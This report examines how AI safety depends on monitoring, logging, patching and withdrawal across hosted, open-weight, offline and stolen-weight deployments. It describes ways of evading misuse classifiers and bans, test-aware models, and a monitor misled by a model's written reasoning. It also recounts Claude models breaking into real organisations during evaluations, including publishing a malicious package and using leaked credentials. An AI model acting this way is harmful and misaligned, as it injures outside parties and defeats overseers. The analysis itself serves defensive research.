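# AI safety strategies that depend on monitoring and patching after deployment

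## What monitoring, logging and updating provide, and where they are missing

AI developers do much of their safety work after deploying a model. They test it beforehand, but they also monitor how people use it, keep logs, fix faults as they appear, and withdraw the model if a fault is serious enough. Misuse filters, oversight of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction), incident response and gradual release all assume, to some degree, that the developer still controls the model once other people are using it.

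Whether that assumption is true depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on servers that its provider controls, and users reach it over a network. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced, and run or alter the model. Models also run on edge hardware, meaning phones, vehicles, robots, sensors and local machines away from a central data centre. Some run in air-gapped deployments, on networks with no outside connection. The developer has less control in most of these settings, and none in some.

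### Four powers over a deployed model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this rollback as something a developer can do with a closed model but not with an open one.

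*Live monitoring* means observing a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs, soon enough to intervene. For the GPT-4o fault, a second program could have checked each reply before the user saw it and held back any that approved of a plan for self-harm. *Logging* means keeping records of what a model did so that people can examine them later. Engineers cannot use logs to stop a reply, but they can search them to work out which kinds of prompt triggered the fault and count the people who received a dangerous answer. *Updating*, or patching, means changing a deployed model or its safeguards to correct a fault. *Withdrawal* means ending the use of a deployed model, for one user or for all. OpenAI combined updating and withdrawal when it replaced the faulty version with an older one, and no user had to install anything.

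A developer with no monitoring or logs can still learn of a problem from users, journalists or researchers, though more slowly and in less detail. Outsiders cannot make up for a missing ability to update or withdraw a model, because a researcher who finds a fault in someone else's model cannot repair or withdraw every copy of it.

Governments also rely on these powers. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that US officials ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to limit foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended them. Such an order only makes sense for a model that someone can still switch off.

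### Seven deployments

A developer normally holds the four powers as follows, though individual products differ. For example, a phone app that sends every prompt back to its maker allows nearly as much logging as a hosted service.

| Deployment | Live monitoring | Logging | Updating | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes: every request crosses the provider's servers | Yes: the provider can store what crosses them | Yes: one change on the servers reaches all users | Yes: the provider can close an account or switch the model off |
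| Hosted model, no retained logs | Yes: a filter can still check a request as it passes | No: the text is gone once the reply has left | Yes: the provider still runs the servers | Yes for all users; for one user, only on evidence caught live |
| Air-gapped at a customer's site | Customer only: no traffic leaves the network | Customer only: records stay inside unless the customer hands them over | With the customer's consent: someone has to bring the new version in | Customer only: the developer can end the contract but cannot reach the machine |
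| Proprietary model on a phone | No: prompts and replies stay on the handset | Mostly no: the developer gets only what the app sends back | Yes, with delay: fixes arrive with an app or system update | Partly: the developer can disable the model at the next connection, but a phone kept offline goes on running it |
| Embedded in a vehicle, robot or sensor with intermittent connection | Only during contact: nobody outside can watch in between | Yes, with delay: the device stores records and uploads them later | Yes, with delay: a fix waits for the next contact | Yes, with delay: so does an order to stop |
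| Open-weight model | No: it runs on other people's machines | No: any records belong to whoever runs it | New copies only: the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch | No: existing copies go on working and circulating |
| Stolen weights | No: the thief runs the model out of sight | No: the thief controls any records | No: the thief has no reason to accept a patch | No: the developer may not know where the copies are, or that they exist |

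A developer may be able to do some of monitoring, logging and updating for a model without being able to do the rest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. If such a model started to mistake one disease for another, its maker could send a correction to every phone that came back into coverage, but would not know that a correction was needed until a farmer complained. The provider of a hosted service without logs can stop a request in progress but cannot review it afterwards. If a delivery robot uploads its records each night, its maker can get a full account of an accident, but nobody outside the robot could have prevented it.

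With an air-gapped system, the customer holds the powers to monitor, log and update. A lawsuit documents one such arrangement, for Anthropic's model Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a government lawyer argued that the company might manipulate future software updates to interfere with military operations. Anthropic replied that it couldn't, telling a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its technology and no technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. In a filing for the company, quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Ramasamy wrote that staff cannot log in to modify or disable a model during an operation, that they cannot see the prompts military users enter, and that updates need the approval of both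 the government and its cloud provider.

Anthropic, which had been accused of planning sabotage, had an obvious reason to say that it could not update its model on Pentagon systems without consent. The government's lawyer did not dispute this in court and conceded that the government had no evidence to the contrary, though an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The judge later ruled for Anthropic on the ground that the Pentagon had punished it for its criticism, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports. The Pentagon could also withdraw the model, and largely did. By September 2026, 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

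A developer loses all four powers at once if a model's weights are stolen. Casper and colleagues write that no reliable method exists for stopping people from using and sharing open weights once they are released, and the same is true of stolen weights. In some respects theft is worse than open release. A developer who plans to publish weights can test the model with publication in mind, whereas one who plans to host it may rely on filters that run on the server and are not part of the weights. Thieves can also take a model that the developer had judged too dangerous to release at all. Every "yes" in the table's row for hosted models therefore depends on the developer having the only copy.

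### Auditing a strategy for hidden dependence

A reader can find out how far a safety strategy depends on monitoring, logging and updating by writing it as a chain of steps that leads to a conclusion, and marking which of the three each step needs. For a given deployment, the reader can then cross out the steps that need something missing there and see what the remaining steps support. Usually they still support a weaker form of the conclusion.

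Take the reasoning that makes the GPT-4o episode look like a success, or at least a contained failure:

1. Testers examine the model before release and find nothing serious. (No power over the deployed model.)
2. If a fault got past them, someone notices it in use. (Live monitoring or logging, or else reports from outside.)
3. Engineers establish what sets it off and whom it has affected. (Logging.)
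4. The developer corrects the model. (Updating.)
5. The faulty version stops running. (Withdrawal.)

The conclusion is that a fault which slips past testing does harm for a short time only.

For a proprietary model on a phone, step 2 depends on outside reports. Engineers can try to reproduce the fault in the laboratory, but they cannot count the people it affected. The correction goes out with the next update, so the harm ends for people who install it, once they do.

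For an open-weight model, step 2 still works fairly well, since anyone may study the weights. Step 5 is no longer possible, and step 4 is reduced to publishing a better version alongside the old one. The remaining conclusion is that people who want the corrected model can have it. How much that helps depends on who the fault harms. A user whose model gives bad medical advice has a reason to switch, but a user who wants the old version's help with fraud has a reason to keep it, and can also remove safeguards by further training. Being unable to make users switch can therefore leave a strategy against accidents partly effective but make a strategy against misuse fail.

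At an air-gapped site, the audit also has to establish whether the customer is able and willing to carry out the monitoring or patching step. A military customer with its own engineers could keep logs and act on them. But a strategy meant to restrain that customer defeats its purpose if it relies on the customer to carry it out.

When later steps are missing, safety also depends more on step 1, testing before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that this testing has become harder to do reliably, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after deployment. This is a reason to monitor a model closely if its developer can still observe and correct it. If the developer can't, there is reason to trust the original test less,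 and no later step can make up for what it missed.

Some proposals state openly that they depend on monitoring and updating after deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) does so for a contract covering classified work. It lists three red lines (mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions) and calls them "more enforceable" than the terms of other agreements, partly because the deployment is cloud-only and "not at the edge". OpenAI argues that because the model stays in the cloud, requests pass through safeguards that OpenAI operates. These include classifiers, programs that sort permitted from forbidden use, which OpenAI runs and updates so that it can verify for itself that nobody crosses the lines. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. These steps need live monitoring, updating and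 withdrawal. If the same model ran on a drone with no link home, the remaining constraints would be the contract's wording, the law behind it and whatever refusals training has built into the model.

This is OpenAI's own account of a contested deal, and the chain is weak at one point even in the cloud, because a classifier checks the text that goes in and out but not what an analyst later does with the answer. Still, the account shows exactly which condition would have to change for the promise to lapse. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied the same customer for classified work, but by their own accounts one kept powers that the other did not have, so a reader can infer very little about a developer's powers from the fact that the work is classified.

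More often, proposals leave the dependence unstated. Sokhansanj (2025) reviews the AI policy literature in *Local AI Governance* and finds that it frequently makes an "often unspoken" assumption that the computers running AI sit in data centres, where regulators can at least see them. He argues that technical safeguards rest on a similar assumption, that users will not retrain a model to remove its protections and then run it out of sight. His review is one author's selective reading and does not count how many proposals make the assumption, so it is better evidence that the assumption is common than that it is universal.

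A safety argument that depends on monitoring or patching without saying so can cause harm when a model's deployment changes and nobody revisits the argument. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how fast deployment can change. Moonshot released it on 23 October 2026 as a hosted model only and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights came out on 4 November, so any safety argument that relied on Moonshot's ability to monitor or patch the model could hold for only twelve days.

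### How much AI runs out of the developer's reach

This matters because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index that compares models over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag depends on when models are released. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out and has grown by a day each day since.

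Other methods give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum analysis, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. Public benchmarks may understate the gap because developers can tune a model to the questions, on purpose or by accident. All of these figures concern general ability, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

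Even so, the estimates agree well enough to indicate how long monitoring helps. If a provider finds that its new model can do something dangerous and restricts that ability with filters and account bans, the restrictions are effective until a comparable model is available without them. Based on the figures above, that is somewhere between two and ten months.

Use on local machines is much harder to measure, for the same reason that it is hard to monitor. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is downloaded over 3 million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of local use, because one person may download the same model many times, a single copy may serve a whole company, and some copies run in rented data centres. The figure shows that copies are spreading in large numbers, but it is very little help in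 working out what people do with them.

Running models locally has been getting technically easier for some time. Sokhansanj describes several methods that reduce the hardware a model needs. Quantisation rounds the model's weights to fewer digits, from 32 or 16 bits down to as few as three, so that it takes up less memory. A mixture-of-experts design activates only some of the parameters for each input. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. There is also demand for local models, much of it from people who do not want a provider to see their activity. Researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports, and lawyers worry that using a cloud service that logs their prompts could make them lose confidentiality or even legal privilege. These users choose local models because they lack monitoring and logging, so they are unlikely to accept a version that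 restores either.

Visibility is patchy even where developers have access. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and published as NIST AI 800-4, catalogues the difficulties that practitioners raise. It draws on 87 papers, expanded from an initial 23 by following citations, and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 (one with federal staff, one with outside experts, and a larger one with 157 people from industry, research and evaluation). Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The catalogue does not measure how common each difficulty is, and its literature stops at June 2025.

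Several of those difficulties qualify the "yes" entries for hosted models. A developer often sells access to another firm, which builds a product on top. Each firm then sees only part of what happens, and the developer learns how people use the product only if the other firm monitors use and passes the information on. Logs are spread across distributed systems, and when many agents are running, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all of them at one moment. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also block sharing. Employees use AI on personal accounts that their employer never sees. Cost and uncertainty about what to do when monitoring finds something odd also came up repeatedly. A provider may therefore be able to monitor and log but make little use of that ability, and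 an audit that assumes the provider uses it will be too favourable.

Rao and colleagues offer much less on deployments outside the developer's reach. One workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and Rao and colleagues cite papers with the similar view that a decentralised ecosystem makes downstream use hard to follow. Another participant asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped, secure environment. Rao and colleagues list this question among the barriers to monitoring but give no method for monitoring such a system.

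## Filtering requests and banning misusers

Misuse filtering uses all four powers over a hosted model, so it becomes much less effective when the model leaves the provider's servers. If someone asks a hosted model how to make a virus spread more easily between people, several obstacles make it harder to get a useful answer, but only the model's own refusal is part of the weights.

### One request through a hosted service

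Developers can train the model itself to refuse requests by showing it examples of what to refuse and rewarding the replies that human or AI raters prefer. Such refusals do not require the developer to control the model after deployment. But users can get round them fairly easily, since a model that refuses a direct request may still comply with a reworded one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its overview of safeguards that this training changes a model's surface behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities in place.

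Providers therefore add classifiers, which check the conversation separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original design, in which one classifier screens the prompt and another screens the reply while the model is still writing it. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and what to block (the "constitution"), then trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. If the virus request gets past the model's trained refusal, the second classifier can still cut the answer off partway, which requires live monitoring.

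When a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is blocked, it can go to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked requests for offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user has typed nothing suspicious. Programmers who use the model through its API, the interface that lets software send it requests, have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops without going to another model.

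Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes a broad filter easier to tolerate. A student with an innocent virology question still gets an answer from a capable model, while someone planning an attack gets only the weaker model's help. Rerouting requires live monitoring, and the provider alone must hold the stronger model's weights, because a user with a copy of Fable 5 could ask it directly.

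Some misuse cannot be detected from any single request, so reviewing accounts for it depends entirely on logging. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and of espionage or extortion campaigns that only show up across many requests. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Its staff normally cannot read this data, but when an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log they cannot alter records each access.

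If the investigators conclude that the person with the virus question means harm, they can ban the account, which withdraws access for that user only. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the team also identifies who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows, and publishes regular reports on the methods it has seen. Writing those reports also requires logs.

Finally, the provider can update the filter by retraining its classifier. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85%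 less often. Anthropic did this to reduce false alarms, but a developer can use the same procedure to close a gap that an attacker has found. Customers who use the model through other companies' clouds had to wait longer for the new version.

### How well the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's measurements of successive classifier designs. Attackers could get past the original pair of classifiers by scattering a request through harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that a classifier could not interpret it without the prompt. Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

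To reduce computation, the researchers added a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. They calculate that, for an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

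Paid testers then tried to get each design to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions and they scored each answer as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Running cost, original design = 100 |
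|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last column compares the classifiers' costs with each other, not with the cost of running the main model. An earlier version of the original pair added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

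The figures for cost and refusals are firmer than the rest of this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final design's classifiers on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting them affect the replies. The classifiers would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused is at most that.

The comparison of robustness is less reliable. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final design, after 30 hours of work on it and some 1,700 hours of testing overall. At the original pair's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up between three and four, but chance would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty rules, the questions and the protected model also changed between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers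 to all eight questions, in the final design. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find some in the two-stage design without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's launch testing of Fable 5 also found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. That result indicates how much work an attacker can expect, but it does not prove that no such method exists.

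These measurements cover only weapons questions. In computer security, defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, and Anthropic tells Fable 5 users to expect frequent switches to the weaker model on such requests.

### What a provider learns from its logs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. They range from a network of fake dating apps to systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

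The victims could have reported some of this. Someone cheated by a fake dating app has the messages and may complain to the police, but can't tell which model helped build the app, what its makers asked for or what the model refused. A dissident may never learn that the surveillance system exists. Anthropic could connect these operations to particular accounts and models because it had records of the requests, although its investigators also take leads from partners and public sources.

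Anthropic reports that the operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, appeared in only one case, which concerned illicit distillation. This finding requires logs from all of these models. It does not show that Fable 5's stronger safeguards kept attackers away, because Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period and a list of disrupted operations cannot include those that nobody noticed.

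In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, which investigators can see only by following requests through a whole operation. The study covered only the banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the September report covers only the most notable cases. Neither includes the number of attacks that escaped detection, so the share that monitoring catches can't be calculated from them.

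### The same request on a downloaded model

If the person puts the virus question to an open-weight model on their own computer, the model may still refuse. The person can then reword the question as often as they like without risking an account ban, or train the model further to remove the refusal. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that hackers can easily overcome the safeguards of older open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. At worst, he says, an attacker can start a new session and try again.

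A developer can also publish a guard model for people to run alongside the main model. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model that checks text against a policy written by whoever runs it. A guard need not require much extra computation, since a linear probe of the kind Anthropic uses adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the main model. But whoever runs the main model also controls the guard, and can switch it off or never install it. The developer also doesn't learn what got past the guard.

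Few safeguards against deliberate misuse remain for open-weight models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, call these safeguards immature and report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Accidental misuse is different because the user has no motive to defeat the safeguard. Someone who asks a local model which cleaning products to mix for a stubborn stain does not want to make a poisonous gas. They will welcome a refusal or a warning, and most such users will never change the settings. For them, a safeguard that is on by default can work about as well on a laptop as on a server.

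Many people use a downloaded model that someone else runs. If a school runs one on its own server with a guard model in front, for example, the pupils can't switch the guard off. The school can also keep logs, install a better guard and close a pupil's account, none of which the model's developer can do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to such downstream operators. How well this works depends on the operator, and it offers no protection if the operator is the misuser.

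False alarms matter more when a model runs offline. If a guard blocks ordinary medical questions, honest users have a reason to remove it, and then it no longer protects them from accidents either. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because it could narrow the filter for everyone a few weeks later. The publisher of an open-weight model has to get the filter's breadth roughly right at release.

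### Leaks in hosted monitoring

Hosted monitoring also has gaps, and a defender of open weights could fairly object that the comparison so far has been too favorable to hosting.

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of abuse-monitoring logs, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the remaining live checks judge each interaction alone. These checks therefore miss the patterns across interactions that Anthropic keeps logs to detect.

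Anthropic tried to close the gap by requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, and met resistance at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft stopped offering the model to its own staff because the rule conflicted with Microsoft's zero-retention standard, but continued to offer it to customers. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 without retention for their own internal applications for a limited time, though the live classifiers still apply. These organisations include banks and hospitals, which are unlikely to use the models for extortion themselves, but criminals steal their login credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists such thefts among recent months' misuse and says that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

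Both companies are now building systems that search for patterns without letting their own staff read the text. With Anthropic's system, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and warnings go directly to them. OpenAI would receive warnings that it could act on, each with a category and a severity, but it would not see the text behind them. Either system could alert a bank that a stranger was using its account. Anthropic's helps less if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, since the warning goes to their organisation. Investigators would also have less to publish, because they would see the prompts only when a customer chose to share them.

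Encrypted inference would limit monitoring more than the customer-held keys in these designs, which protect stored records but still let automated systems read the text. The servers would process requests that the provider could never read. The provider could filter them only by running a classifier inside the protected computation and trusting its result. It could still update or withdraw the model, but it would have little evidence for banning anyone.

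Resold access is already a practical problem. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its officials, whom Johnson quotes, attribute the attackers' speed and low costs to software first built for authorised security testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who uses an open model avoids the provider altogether. One who buys from a reseller can conceal their identity by using someone else's account, where the provider may see many people's requests mixed together. If the provider bans that account, the reseller can open or steal another.

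The NCSC does not say how many attacks used each route, so its report cannot show how often hosted filters fail. The report does suggest that the filters have some effect, because few attackers would bother with illegal resellers if open models served every attacker equally well. However, some buyers may just want to avoid running their own hardware.

Partial monitoring also hinders misuse. Resold requests still pass through the live classifiers, and disguising a request to evade them tends to make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions in two such ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to discourage organised probing of its filters.

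Monitoring requests also yields evidence. When attackers use open models, investigators have to rely on what the victims saw and what the attackers left behind, which can be a lot. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC named the main attack tool, Artex, and five others, and found the tools easy to detect for now because they make so much noise on a network. CrowdStrike even knew what instructions one attacker had given before an AI agent broke into an Argentine healthcare organisation within 90 minutes. But outside investigators can't count on finding such instructions, and when the attacker runs a downloaded model, there is no account to close.

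How much filters and bans hinder an attacker depends on what else the attacker can use. In hacking, older open models are already good enough for many attackers, and the NCSC says that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses that ordinary security practice would nearly always protect against. A filter on the best hosted model does little to stop those attacks. Filtering is more useful in biology. By Anthropic's assessment, Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities that they could not find anywhere else, so blocking the virus request withholds something of value. Once an open-weight model is as capable in biology, that person will no longer need Anthropic's servers, however good its classifiers have become.

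## Supervising AI agents while they act

A chatbot produces text, which a filter can check before anyone acts on it. An agent also runs commands, moves files and logs in to other systems, so it can do damage even without a malicious user. AI control means limiting and supervising an agent so that it does no serious harm even if the model is not trustworthy. The precautions are much the same whether the model has bad aims or is merely careless, so the people in charge don't need to know which.

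An AI agent might look after an organisation's computers by installing software, deleting old files and resetting passwords. Its owner gives it only the permissions the job needs and isolates it from other systems. A person or a second program watches what it does and can stop it. When either catches a problem, someone changes the model or its surroundings to stop it happening again.

A monitor needs to see all the agent's actions, including those it takes through other programs. It also has to respond before the harm is done. An agent can delete a backup in a second, so a nightly review of the logs would come too late to stop it, though it might catch an intrusion that takes two days. If the monitor refers doubtful cases to a person, that person must be reachable. Investigators need saved records to work out what went wrong, and whoever fixes the fault needs a way to change or withdraw the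 model.

### The same agent at head office and at sea

Suppose a survey company runs this agent at its head office, using a hosted model. The company runs a second copy, from downloaded weights, on a workstation aboard a ship with no outside connection.

| Part of control | Head office, hosted model | Ship, offline |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Yes | Yes: the company sets them before the ship sails |
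| Isolation | Yes, if someone has configured the network correctly | Yes: the agent can reach only what is on board |
| Live monitoring | By the company and the provider | Only by a program or person on board |
| Stopping the agent | By the company or the provider | Only on board |
| Outside review | Yes, from retained records | No, until someone brings the records ashore |
| Comparison across copies | Yes: the provider can search many customers' records | No: the crew have one machine's records |
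| Correcting the model | Yes: the provider can change it for everyone | No, until someone installs a new version |

The crew can still prevent a good deal of harm, and the ship is safer than head office in one respect, because an agent with no connection can't break into anyone else's systems. But it's hard for the crew to tell whether a problem is a one-off or comes from a fault in the model, and hard for them to get the model corrected.

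Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to estimate how much such losses matter. He treats an agent's run as a series of attempts. On each attempt, the agent may finish the task, give up safely, do something outside its permitted scope or carry on, and a monitor may stop it. The chance of an out-of-scope effect on any one attempt is *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. If *h* is the total chance that the run ends on a given attempt, for whatever reason, and these chances stay constant, then the probability of an out-of-scope effect within *K* attempts is

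(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

In an invented example, an agent has an impossible task and up to 100 attempts. It tries something forbidden on 2% of attempts, succeeding half the time, and gives up on 1%. The formula gives a 43% chance that it succeeds in doing something forbidden. A monitor that ends the run on 3% of attempts lowers that chance to 20%. Without the monitor, tighter permissions that let only a tenth of forbidden attempts succeed lower it to 12%. In this example, the ship's owner could more than make up for the missing monitor with better local limits.

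Bouke attributes *a* and the agent's readiness to give up mostly to the developer's training, and *b* mostly to the operator of the environment. Offline, the developer's contribution stays fixed until someone installs a new version, but the operator can still reduce *b*. Nobody can yet put reliable figures into the formula. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents, and none reported everything needed to estimate these chances. An agent may also learn from being blocked, which would change the chances over time.

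He also reviewed 22 incident reports, and in 20 of them the environment had allowed the out-of-scope effect. This is some evidence that local limits are valuable, although developers have less reason to publish incidents in which the limits held.

### What Anthropic learned from its records

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, staff found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration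 had left it open.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One, belonging to a security company, leaked its login credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database.

Anthropic used the records to look for further cases. Its first search missed an incident from January, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

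Researchers can also use the records to rerun a model from a chosen point in an incident after changing the evidence it sees. In reruns from Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026, Mythos 5 was reminded that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the time the model needs to follow it.

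Anthropic changed its explanation after these experiments. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time and out of context, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed.

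None of this prevented the break-ins, though each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to step in. In the four transcripts that Anthropic describes, no supervisor stopped the model. Mythos 5's session timed out, and Opus 4.7 stopped when its target's server no longer responded. An internal research model stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so, and it continued until it had used up its allotted computation. The runs were recorded, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards.

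Anthropic has since built a live monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but its designers already knew what to look for. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions. A local monitor on an offline machine could fail in the same way, and nobody outside would be able to notice.

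Most of the precautions Anthropic now asks of outside testers would also work on the ship. Testers should check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, make sure the task can be solved, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no internet access. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

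Investigating an incident offline would be harder. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Anyone can run an open-weight model, and with a saved transcript they could repeat Anthropic's reruns. But the transcript exists only if the machine's owner kept it, and investigators would still need the developer to give them access to staff and training data. The owner of one machine also could not have done Anthropic's search. A fault that appears in six of 141,006 runs would probably never appear on that machine, and if it did, it would look like an accident.

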